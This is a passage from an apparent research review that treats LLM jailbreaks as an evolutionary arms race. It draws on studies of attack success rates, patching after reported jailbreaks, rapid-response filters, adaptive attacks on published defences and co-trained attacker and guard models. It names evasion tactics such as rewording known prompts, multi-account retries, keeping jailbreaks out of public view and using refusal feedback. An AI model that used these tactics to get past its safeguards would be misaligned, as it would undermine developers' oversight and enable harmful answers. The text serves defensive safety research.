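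These are small models from 2024, and developers have since closed many of the older gaps. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco sent 46,956 requests in fixed disguises to each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Only 80 worked against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. The disguises made up 70% of Franco's attempts against Opus 4.8 but 6% of the successes, so counting the kinds of attack people try can greatly overstate how many kinds work. Franco's most successful method against that model, a search that explores several rewrites of a prompt at once, worked 50 times as often per attempt as the disguises. If attackers copied each other's methods in proportion to success and ignored cost, a disguise used in 99% of attacks, with the search used in the rest, would fall below 1% within three rounds.

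Attackers will often have no such difference to act on. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks against one unchanged version of Grok, and someone who wants one harmful answer can use any of them. That person will probably stop at the first one that works rather than compare them, so an attack that succeeds on 95% of requests has little advantage over one that succeeds on 80%. In the equations, *t* is then close to zero, and the mix changes mostly by chance, which is slow in a large population. If each of 1,000 attackers copied a randomly chosen attacker's method every round, the probability that two attackers used different methods would take about 693 rounds to halve.

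The best attack on a fixed model may also depend on what the attacker wants. Against Opus 4.8, Franco found that PAIR, the method that rewrites a prompt after each refusal, succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests, while the search succeeded on 11.4%. On criminal and economic requests, PAIR succeeded on 4.8% and the search on 11.5%. The two methods had different budgets, so these figures do not prove that either method suits a subject better. If the difference is real, though, attackers seeking malware and attackers seeking help with fraud would keep using different attacks even if the model never changed.

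The same can happen when several models are in use. In the calculation with 60% H hosts, parasites met hosts at random, and P eventually took over. Attackers, however, usually know which model they are facing. A single persuasive message succeeded 7.6% of the time against Fable 5.1, close to the 8.8% for the much more laborious search. Against Fable 5, the figures were 0.4% and 5.0%. An attacker can therefore reasonably use the single message on Fable 5.1 but needs the search on Fable 5. Both methods would stay in use even if neither model changed.

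Novelty probably matters as well, though the evidence is indirect. A researcher who reports a jailbreak that everyone already knows gets little credit, and each of Wang and colleagues' ten papers presents an attack different enough to justify its own publication. New kinds of attack can therefore keep appearing while the target stays the same. Wang and colleagues mention a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 that was robust for its time but fell the following March to a new attack that used computer code. If researchers get credit for unusual attacks, a rare kind has an advantage because it is rare. That would be negative frequency-dependent selection, but caused by the audience for jailbreaks rather than by the defence. It would also favour kinds that nobody has seen before, whereas Hamilton and Zuk's cycle brings back old ones.

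Catalogues of jailbreaks can make this variety look more durable than it is. WildTeaming lists 35 tactics and FAR.AI's toolkit has 67 building blocks, but the two divide attacks differently, so the larger number does not mean more variety. Catalogues also tend to keep methods that have stopped working. Even among the attacks from Liu and colleagues' co-trained attackers, 99% used only five of WildTeaming's 35 tactics.

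### Is selection keeping the variety?

A population can stay varied because selection protects rare types, or because selection is too weak to remove them. Researchers cannot distinguish these two explanations from a single survey, or from a series of surveys in which the mix stays roughly the same. They can distinguish them with the test that De La Fuente and colleagues used on their phages, which involves deliberately changing the mix and then observing which way it moves.

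For jailbreaks, researchers could keep a model and its filters unchanged and recruit two groups of attackers who can see how well each other's attacks work. One group would start with jailbreak A in 10% of its attacks and the other with A in 90%, with jailbreak B making up the rest in both. The invented results below show what the researchers might find after a number of rounds.

| A's share in the group that began at 10% | A's share in the group that began at 90% | Interpretation |
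| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | Each kind gains when it is rare, so selection maintains both |
| 11% | 88% | Selection barely acts, and both kinds remain because nothing removes them |
| 90% | over 99% | A is better at any frequency, and selection is removing B |

The researchers would have to exclude new kinds of attack or count them separately. Otherwise, a steady supply of new kinds could hide the fact that each kind was disappearing.

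The first result would show selection maintaining variety, but not in the way Hamilton and Zuk proposed, because the defence would not have changed. To find the cause, the researchers could give every attacker the same harmful request. If rare attacks then lost their advantage, it had come from the attackers' different goals. The researchers could also reward only success, with no credit for originality, to see whether rewarding novelty had produced the advantage. Finally, they could let the defence respond to common attacks. An advantage that appeared only then would be the kind that Hamilton and Zuk's model requires.

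Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are probably the best place to look outside the laboratory. The developer cannot patch downloaded copies, so each version remains a fixed defence for as long as anyone uses it. The mix of successful jailbreaks against an old version should narrow over the months if selection is strong and drift slowly if it is weak.

People who have a model's weights can remove its refusals directly, and then they don't need a jailbreak. Liu and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 altered in this way, and it gave harmful answers to 55.3% of plain harmful requests, compared with 6.3% for the original. The people who still send jailbreaks to an old open model might therefore be an unusual group, more interested in the attacks than in the answers.

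## Defences patched after an attack is reported

When someone finds a jailbreak, other people copy it. Once commercial developers learn of it, they usually retrain the model or add a filter to block it, and the people who relied on it look for another. Patching can therefore make a jailbreak less useful because many people are using it, which a fixed defence cannot do.

### Why a rare jailbreak might last longer

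Suppose that each use of a jailbreak has a probability *q* of alerting the developer. If attackers use it *n* times a day, the probability that it goes unnoticed for *d* days is

(1 − *q*)^(*nd*).

If *q* is one in 10,000, a jailbreak that attackers use 1,000 times a day has a 5% chance of going unnoticed for a month, and one that they use ten times a day has a 97% chance. An attacker who wants a method that will still work next month is better off with the rare one. This advantage of rarity is negative frequency-dependent selection, and the defence produces it, as Hamilton and Zuk's model requires.

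Both jailbreaks are used 10,000 times on average before the alert. If the fix then takes a day, the common one is used another 1,000 times and the rare one another ten. A common jailbreak could therefore do more harm in total, even though the developer removes it sooner.

The design of some defences gives rare attacks an advantage. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a filter that searches for new jailbreak collections every week or month and chooses among them partly by popularity. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a filter that the security company Sangfor sells to protect its customers' models. Software sorts unfamiliar conversations into groups by topic, and human reviewers see a group only once it has at least 30 conversations.

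But developers also learn about jailbreaks that hardly anyone has used. Sangfor's staff collect jailbreaks from research papers and security forums as well as customers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks from published papers, government testers and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting attacks. The more a developer relies on such reports, the less a jailbreak's rarity protects it from being patched.

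To confirm that rarity helps, researchers would need to know how often attackers used each jailbreak, how well it worked, and when the developer noticed and fixed it. They would then have to compare equally effective jailbreaks, because a more effective one attracts more users and also gives the developer more reason to fix it, which could make popularity look like the cause of the fix. Developers rarely release usage data because of privacy. Researchers could instead run an experiment that gives testers equally effective jailbreaks and randomly assigns how often they use each one on a monitored service.

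### The Fable 5 patch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

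Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers, to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The two sides seem to have judged the danger differently. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' cyber abilities. Anthropic called the technique a borderline case involving routine defensive work, and reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. The patch may therefore do less to hide these vulnerabilities than to keep attackers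 from using Fable 5's greater abilities.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders cannot weigh the added false positives against the 99%. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, and users had complained about this before the suspension, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes.

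That figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gave no success rate for modified versions of it, which a determined attacker would try next. Researchers from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

The episode clearly shows a developer patching a reported attack, but it is a poor example of a common attack losing its advantage. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the technique had spread beyond the researchers who found it. Its rarity did not protect it, because those researchers reported it. The response was also unusual, since few jailbreaks lead a government to restrict a model.

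Anthropic's plans for handling later jailbreaks could give rare ones more of an advantage. The company opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5 and proposed scoring each report on four criteria: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak already circulating online scores higher on the last criterion. If the score determines how quickly Anthropic responds, the company will take longer to fix an equally powerful jailbreak that only a few people know.

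On 30 June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In tests published in August, Timm and colleagues found none in Fable 5 or its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Franco found that narrower attacks still worked occasionally. Social media posts claiming new jailbreaks are weaker evidence, because a screenshot of one success doesn't show how often an attack works. There is no public record of what attackers did once the Amazon technique failed, so we can't tell whether they moved to rarer methods.

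### How long jailbreaks last in public

The best record of jailbreaks in public use covers ChatGPT's first year. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, the chat service Discord, and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for larger families. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days. These figures don't necessarily contradict the idea that rare jailbreaks last longer, because the study measured how long people kept sharing a jailbreak rather than how long it worked, and people have little reason to share a bad one. Larger families will also span more time by chance. If people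 posted prompts at random over a year, a family of two would span 122 days on average and a family of 30 would span about 341.

Shen and colleagues also tested the prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The attack success rates, shown in the table, are more direct evidence on whether rarity helps.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
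| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Between March and November, the average success rate fell by 85% for prompts from large families and by 75% for those from small ones. We would expect this if OpenAI had noticed the common jailbreaks first, but the difference is modest. The gap between the best prompts is larger, but Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from small families and only 55 from large ones, so there were more chances of finding an unusually successful prompt among the small families. Only three prompts from small families still worked more than 80% of the time.

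The November version seems to have recognised the wording of known jailbreaks. It refused many of them even when the attached question was a simple sum. Rewording a jailbreak often got past this defence. Changing 10% of the words in the most effective common prompt raised its success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. A patch this narrow gives more of an advantage to prompts with rare wording than to rare kinds of attack.

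Some attackers clearly believed that publicity would make a jailbreak stop working sooner. People sharing one family of prompts that began on Discord asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. The family took 109 days to reach the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. There is also some evidence that attackers abandoned or adapted older jailbreaks. The oldest large family stopped spreading after October 2023, which Shen and colleagues thought might be a result of patching. One Discord user spent 250 days refining and sharing 36 jailbreaks, adapting them to newer models.

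In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used timestamped jailbreaks from ten months of 2023 to measure how quickly a detector goes out of date. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Attackers' methods changed slowly enough that nearly all of the later jailbreaks still resembled the early ones. A detector retrained every week, using its own past judgements as labels, missed only 0.3% in the final month.

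In the same data, popular prompts replaced one another over the year, as they would if patches were driving attackers away from older ones. However, the researchers had no record of actual use. They simulated it from votes on a jailbreak website, assuming half of the users chose the prompts with the most votes and half chose those gaining votes fastest. Assuming that half chose the fastest-rising prompts makes the popular prompts change quickly with or without patches. The data also exclude attackers who deliberately tried to evade the detector.

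### Blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

If a patch stops only the exact prompt that the developer saw, attackers can get around it by changing a few words. A patch that stops every attack of the same kind forces them to find a different kind, so having many kinds of attack becomes much more valuable to them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a filter could learn from very few examples.

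The researchers tested several defences, using one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak. Another language model wrote up to 1,000 variations on each kind, and one of the defences was a filter trained on the results. The filter cut the success rate of the six kinds by a factor of more than 240. It also cut the success rate of modified versions it had not seen, such as the same kind of attack in a different code, by a factor of more than 15. Attacks of both sorts together succeeded about 1.3% of the time after the patch, compared with about 12% when the filter was trained without the generated variations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

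According to Peng and colleagues, relying on this approach requires that the developer learn of new jailbreaks quickly and that an attacker need many answers to do serious harm. If one answer is enough, the patch comes too late. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that patches every 24 hours, so that someone with a universal jailbreak might get only a few useful answers before it stops working. To check its patches, this developer edits a known jailbreak in several ways and gives each version to a different tester. Results from such tests on Fable 5 would be far more informative than the 99% figure.

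A year later, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) reported in *AdaptiveGuard* that a small filter typically needed only two updates, each from a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack. They also updated one filter against ten kinds in succession, testing it on each kind straight after the update for that kind. It ended up blocking all the test prompts of each kind, but the result doesn't show whether it still blocked the first kind after learning the tenth.

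Live use of the Sangfor filter provides that information. Between April and June 2026, 15 new threats got past the filter, and the automated system that Ming and colleagues built patched it against 14 of them. The system tried twice to patch it against the other, an attack in a language with little training data, and failed both times before people took over. Each fix took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 by hand. The researchers followed six threats in detail: three kinds of jailbreak and three harmful subjects that the filter had not covered. The scores below are out of 100 and fall when the filter misses an attack or blocks something harmless.

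| Threat, in order of patching | Before any patch | After its own patch | After all six patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical notation | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

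No threat's score fell by more than 0.6 between the patch made for it and the last patch. The filter gained six kinds of resistance in six rounds and kept all of them, which is an arms race on the defender's side. The rounds covered only two months, but they involved real threats in a working product.

### Do old attacks return?

Old jailbreaks could return, as parasites do in Hamilton and Zuk's cycle, only if defences lost resistance to attacks that had gone out of use. The Sangfor system prevents this almost by design. Each new version is trained from scratch on examples of every past threat, and is deployed only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

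Hamilton's sexual populations also stored resistance genes, but these became rare when they were not useful. A developer's archive can keep every old defence active. Keeping the archived examples seems to matter. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it classified with the least certainty, it caught 97.8% of jailbreaks instead of 99.8%, slightly fewer than it would have caught with no retraining.

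Later models generally resist old attacks better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that attacks usually succeeded less often against newer models. Some larger models were more vulnerable to elaborate attacks, probably because they were better at following complicated instructions. The average success rate could also fall even when some individual attacks had started working again.

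That can happen by accident in several ways. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the weakening of refusals during later training as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an update for one task can change what a model refuses elsewhere. Even repeating the same training can change which attacks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), only 151 of 3,212 jailbreak prompts worked at least nine times in ten on all twelve models, and another 215 worked no more than one time in ten on any of them. Reliable jailbreaks were also less likely to carry over between models built on different base models, so moving to a new base might reopen some old gaps and close others.

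In a small example from the Sangfor results, the filter's performance drifted on a kind of attack it had not yet been trained on. Its score on one published attack using mathematical notation was 78.2 after the first patch, 70.8 after the second and 77.3 after the fifth.

Larger regressions may occur between commercial models. Franco's single persuasive message worked far more often against Fable 5.1 than against the earlier Fable 5. The attacking model also changed, which may explain part of the increase, and the comparison doesn't show whether any particular patch had failed. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) found a related pattern in the security of code that models write. For three Chinese model families, the gap between writing working code and writing secure code widened in a middle version and narrowed again in the newest one. Comparing only the first and last versions would have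 missed this. The study did not test jailbreaks, but studies of returning attacks could easily make the same mistake.

An accidental regression differs from Hamilton and Zuk's cycle, in which resistance declines because the parasite it stops has become rare. Efforts to reduce over-refusal could produce a similar decline. Anthropic has said that it will refine the Fable 5 classifier to block fewer harmless requests. If it loosened the classifier because the Amazon technique had fallen out of use, and attackers then revived the technique, the contest would have completed one cycle. Anthropic can avoid this by testing each looser version against that technique.

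The cost of keeping old examples could have the same effect. Piet and colleagues note that retraining on everything becomes steadily more expensive. Sangfor's system already discards 30 to 50% of the new examples it generates for each threat. Even so, at the pace of its first two months, it would add about 200,000 examples a year, as many as the original filter was trained on. To save money, a developer would probably discard examples of attacks that nobody had used for years, but those are the attacks a cycle would bring back.

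To look for such a cycle, researchers could test each patched jailbreak on every later version of a model and record how often attackers were still using it. If models lose resistance by accident, they should lose it about as often for jailbreaks in regular use as for abandoned ones. If there is a cycle, they should lose it mainly for abandoned jailbreaks, and attackers should then start using those again.

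## Attackers who study the defence

In Hamilton and Zuk's model, both parasite types already exist, or mutation produces each at a constant rate. The arrival of H hosts does not create P parasites, which spread only because they leave more offspring. Biologists call this kind of variation undirected. An attacker, however, can work out what probably caused a refusal and change the next attempt accordingly. This variation is directed, because the defence affects which attacks people try as well as which ones succeed.

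### Parasites that change their surface

Some parasites seem to come close to this. *Trypanosoma brucei*, the single-celled parasite that causes sleeping sickness, lives in the blood, where antibodies can reach it. Each cell is covered by a dense coat of one protein. The parasite has around 1,000 genes for different versions of this protein, according to Stockdale, Swiderski and colleagues (2008) in *Antigenic Variation in Trypanosoma brucei*. Each cell uses only one at a time. The parasites can also assemble new versions from incomplete genes (*Competition among variants is predictable and contributes to the antigenic variation dynamics*), much as attackers recombine parts of old jailbreaks.

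The host's antibodies against the parasite's current coat kill most of the parasites. According to *Genome hyperevolution and the success of a parasite*, the survivors are cells that had already switched to another coat, and they multiply until the host makes antibodies against that one too. *An Overview of Trypanosoma brucei Infections* concludes that the host selects among the coats but does not drive the switching. The variation is therefore undirected, even though the parasite always seems to stay ahead of the host.

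The gut parasite *Giardia lamblia* comes closer to reacting. It has genes for 136 surface proteins and also displays one at a time. In *Antibodies to variable surface antigens induce antigenic variation in the intestinal parasite* (2023), Tenaglia, Luján and colleagues exposed parasites to a low dose of antibodies against the protein they were displaying. After three days, almost none still displayed it.

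Single parasites founded about as many colonies with the antibody as without it, so the antibody was not simply killing every parasite that failed to switch. The team also adapted a test, published by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück in 1943, of whether bacteria become resistant to phages before or after meeting them. If parasites switch spontaneously, the number of switched cells should differ widely between separate cultures, because a cell that switches early leaves many switched descendants. If the antibody causes the switching, the numbers should be similar. The variance between cultures was more than 100 times the mean without the relevant antibody and less than a tenth of the mean with it. The switching rate was also about 70 times as high with the antibody.

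*Giardia* responds to the host's defence, but without foresight, because it appears to switch to a new protein at random. Suppose a host already has antibodies against ten of the 136 proteins, including the current one. A random switch would land on one of the other nine about 7% of the time, so almost any alternative will work. Random switching would work badly against a defence that blocks nearly everything, and an attacker would gain much more there from being able to infer the cause of a refusal.

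Human attackers can also plan ahead. Someone who knows two jailbreaks can keep the second unused until a patch stops the first, whereas a trypanosome cannot deliberately save a surface coat for later.

### Who moves second

Suppose a developer has ten possible defences and an attacker has ten attacks, each of which beats exactly one defence. If the attacker can see which defence the developer has chosen, the attacker always wins. If not, the outcome depends on whether the defence stays the same between tries. The table gives the chance of at least one success.

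| Tries | Fixed defence, attacker knows which | Fixed defence, attacker does not know | Defence redrawn at random for each try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

In the middle column, the attacker rules out each attack that fails, and so finds the right one by the tenth try at the latest. In the last column, a failure doesn't change the chance that the next try succeeds, so the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9^*n*.

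Redrawing the defence delays the first success only a little, from 5.5 tries on average to ten. Its main benefit comes afterwards, because an attacker who has found the match for a fixed defence can reuse it. Getting answers to 100 harmful requests takes about 105 tries on average against a fixed defence and 1,000 against one that changes every time.

This benefit depends on the matching rule. If one attack beat three of the ten defences, an attacker who used it every time would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. An attack that beat all ten would make redrawing pointless. A developer would therefore need several defences that are about equally good but have different weaknesses, and models trained in similar ways may not provide them.

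### Faster responses and the cycle

Attackers who learn quickly can also stop Hamilton and Zuk's cycle, which depends on parasites responding late. If the parasites always match the current mix of hosts, a population with 60% H hosts immediately faces 60% P parasites. With *s* = 0.5, the share of H hosts then falls to 57%, then to 55%, and eventually settles at 50%. The more common host type suffers at once, which damps the cycle as direct frequency dependence does.

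If every parasite switches to whichever host type is more common, the cycle shortens from about 19 generations to two. Starting from 60% H hosts, all the parasites become P, and the share of H hosts falls to 43%. The parasites then all become p, and the share of H hosts returns to 60%. Parasites infect 60% of hosts in one generation and 57% in the next, so hosts never get the periods of low infection that the slower cycle gives them.

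An attack's rarity also matters less when attackers can learn. P parasites that have fallen to 1% of the population need several generations to recover when H hosts return. An attacker can look up or rebuild an old jailbreak in one round, even if nobody has been using it.

Developers cannot respond this quickly. Each patch to the Sangfor filter took at least 16 hours. In the benchmark *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a contest between an attacking model and a defending model lasted up to 15 rounds and took 6.6 minutes on average. At that rate, an attacker could run about 145 contests in a row in the time the fastest patch took.

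### Twelve published defences

Researchers usually test a new defence against an existing collection of attacks, or against general-purpose automated attacks not adapted to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly all attacks in their original tests. The defences included instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and separate filters. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

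Ten of the 12 defences mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material, such as an email, that a model processes for another person. The other two were designed mainly against jailbreaks, and the adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against one and 100% against the other.

Tests of one prompt-injection defence give an idea of how much an attacker gains by studying it. Against a Llama model with this defence, a standard attack from an existing collection succeeded 23% of the time. An automated search that learned from the system's responses, but had no description of the defence, succeeded 76% of the time. An attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded 95% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from trying attacks and observing the responses.

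Some combinations of model and defence did better. Against GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the added defence. The most resistant filter let through 71% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it also cut that model's success rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%, a large loss comparable to severe over-refusal.

Human attackers did better still. More than 500 people took part in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. Only three participants attempted all 29, and the best of them succeeded on 75%. The participants' combined success partly reflects how many people were trying, and restarting the search many times might have narrowed the gap.

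These results show that the original tests greatly overstated how well the defences worked, but not that every current model is this easy to break. The researchers mostly tested single defences, on models from 2025, and deliberately allowed attackers plenty of computing power. In Franco's later study, the most successful adaptive search got harmful answers from Claude Fable 5 on only 5% of attempts, although Franco gave the attackers a much smaller budget. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result is harder to interpret because its tests left out adaptive attacks.

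### Learning or simply trying again

An adaptive attacker usually gets many more tries than a static attack does, so a higher success rate doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything. *Adaptive Adversaries*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, helps separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra tries. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model has a job, such as drafting replies to support tickets, and an attacking model tries to make it break a specific rule. Only the attacker remembers earlier rounds.

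Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests, using three models as both attackers and defenders. They compared how often the attacker had won by the first round with how often it had won by the fifteenth, keeping the scenarios, models and scoring the same.

| Defending model | Attacker wins in round 1 | Attacker wins within 15 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
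| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0%.

The attacker won only three of the 945 contests in the first round. If its chance of winning had been the same in every round, it would have won about 4.7% of contests within 15 rounds, but it actually won 11.4%. Repeated attempts alone might still explain the difference, because three wins are too few to measure the first-round chance accurately. The first-round rate was also low partly because the researchers had revised the scenarios to favour attacks that succeed only after several rounds.

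A smaller experiment provides better evidence. In three of the scenarios, attackers had 15 tries, either with or without access to their earlier attempts and the defender's replies. Attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference remains large without them. Learning from earlier attempts therefore mattered in these scenarios, but it helped Claude Opus 4.6, which won 11 of its 18 contests with history, more than GPT-5.4, which won two of 18.

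### Limits on retries and feedback

In the game with ten defences that change at random, limiting each account to five tries reduces the attacker's chance of success from 88% to 41%, but an attacker with four accounts still gets all 20 tries. A limit therefore works only if the developer can link one person's accounts, or if new accounts cost enough to deter attackers.

The game also gives every try the same chance of success, which is rarely true in practice. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested up to 100 tries per harmful request and found that some requests succeeded nearly every time, while many never succeeded. If one request in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, the average success rate per try is 10%, but 20 tries get an answer to only 10% of requests, rather than the 88% expected if every try had a 10% chance.

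Differences in difficulty between requests could also explain why successes often come early. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), 247 of 477 successful searches against Fable 5 needed only the first step. The easiest requests succeed first and those left are harder, so the success rate can fall even while attackers are still learning.

A limit on retries does little to protect a weak model, because attacks succeed before they reach it. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks succeeded within ten attempts on every harmful goal against one small model, and on 96% of them against a larger one. Stronger models took more attempts to break, so limits protected them much more.

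Attackers also benefit from detailed feedback. *The Attacker Moves Second* explains that a search returning only a yes or no after each attempt is little better than random guessing, because it doesn't show which failures came close. With a lock that has six dials of ten digits each, someone who learns only whether it opened needs about 500,000 tries on average. Someone who also learns how many dials are correct can adjust one dial at a time and needs at most 55.

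Developers can keep a filter's confidence scores secret, but they can hardly hide whether a model answered. Attackers learn something even from a refusal. A vaguer refusal would reveal less, but it would also make it harder for legitimate users to see why a harmless request failed. Attackers may also be able to practise on a model they can download, where no developer limits their attempts or the feedback they get.

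Developers can also use the attacker's earlier attempts. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model see the previous rounds, the same attackers won 17 of 54 contests instead of 31. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation, unless the service links conversations by account.

### What attackers can share

To test whether successful attacks would work for someone else, Jain and colleagues sent the messages from 62 successful contests again, unchanged, to all three models. This turned adaptive attacks into static ones.

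The messages worked again in 67% of trials on the original model but in only 12% on the other two. Even though the original model had not changed, they failed on it a third of the time, probably in large part because models generate their words partly at random. Chance matters in this contest too, though it affects whether an attack works more than which attacks exist.

Attacks adapted to one model therefore seem fairly specific to it, as the matching-alleles model requires. But messages that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72% of trials, while those that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5%. This asymmetry looks more like the gene-for-gene model. The researchers also chose messages that had already worked once on the original models, which inflates the success rates on those models.

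If adapted attacks are this specific, users of different models have little reason to copy each other's exact wording, and several attacks can stay in use across the market. Attackers' general knowledge of a company's defences may apply more widely, but this experiment did not test that.

### Does learning reduce variety?

A single attacker seems to concentrate on whatever works best as it learns. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacking model in three separate runs and rewarded it only for success. After 12 rounds of training, attacks on the same request varied in meaning only 61 to 63% as much as they had at the start. The success rate on the first attempt had risen from almost zero to between 58 and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypothetical situations grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% near the end.

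The defending model was also learning in those runs, which might have forced the attacker into a narrower range. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up with one run per condition, the variety of attacks fell to about half even when the defender never changed. From the first round onwards, successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attempts. An attack that resembled an earlier success was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled a failure, and updating the defender did not measurably reduce this advantage. Hamilton and Zuk's mechanism would have required the defender to make popular attacks less successful.

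Nasr and colleagues similarly noticed that the same types of attack succeeded with and without defences that add special instructions to a model. If a defence doesn't change which attacks do best, it cannot drive a cycle among them, however often attackers adapt.

Counting different texts can hide a loss of variety. By the end of Tava's run against the fixed defender, between 80 and 92% of the attacks in each round began with the same four words, yet attacks on the same request still shared few phrases. Jain and colleagues reported that three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But they counted any difference in wording as a new input, and no two successes were identical. The figure therefore shows only that three attackers, with three times as many contests, won more contests in total than one did, and not that they used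 more kinds of attack.

People who build automated attackers often want varied attacks, because narrow ones can miss weaknesses. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an explicit design goal is that a strong attacker should not settle on a single style. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker that earned extra reward for attacks unlike those in a reference set. This attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar tasks but more often on new ones.

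An attacker who expects the target to change may therefore benefit from keeping methods that are not currently the best. Hamilton's sexual populations gained a similar benefit from storing unused genes. Here, though, the designers rewarded variety in advance, and the extra reward was not reliable. With some settings it made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

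## Training attacker and defender together

A developer can train an attacking model against a defence without waiting for outsiders to study it. The defender learns from each successful attack, and the attacker must then adapt to the improved defender. This co-training resembles the 1982 model more closely than a fixed or patched defence does, because both sides keep adapting to each other. It is also easier to study than a public contest, because researchers can save a copy of each side after every round and later match any attacker with any defender, much as Decaestecker and colleagues did with water fleas and parasites from pond mud.

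### One round, step by step

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) train four attackers and four guards, which are filters that decide whether to block a prompt before it reaches the model. They illustrate a round with the following example, which uses invented numbers.

1. The system picks a harmful request, and two of the attackers each rewrite it as a jailbreak.
2. The protected model, which never changes, answers both versions, and a separate classifier judges the answers. A rewrite earns nothing if it strays from the original request or gets a harmless answer.
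3. All four guards state how confident they are that each prompt needs blocking. Their average confidence is 0.71 for one prompt and 0.24 for the other. An attacker's reward is one minus this average, so the two attackers earn 0.29 and 0.76.
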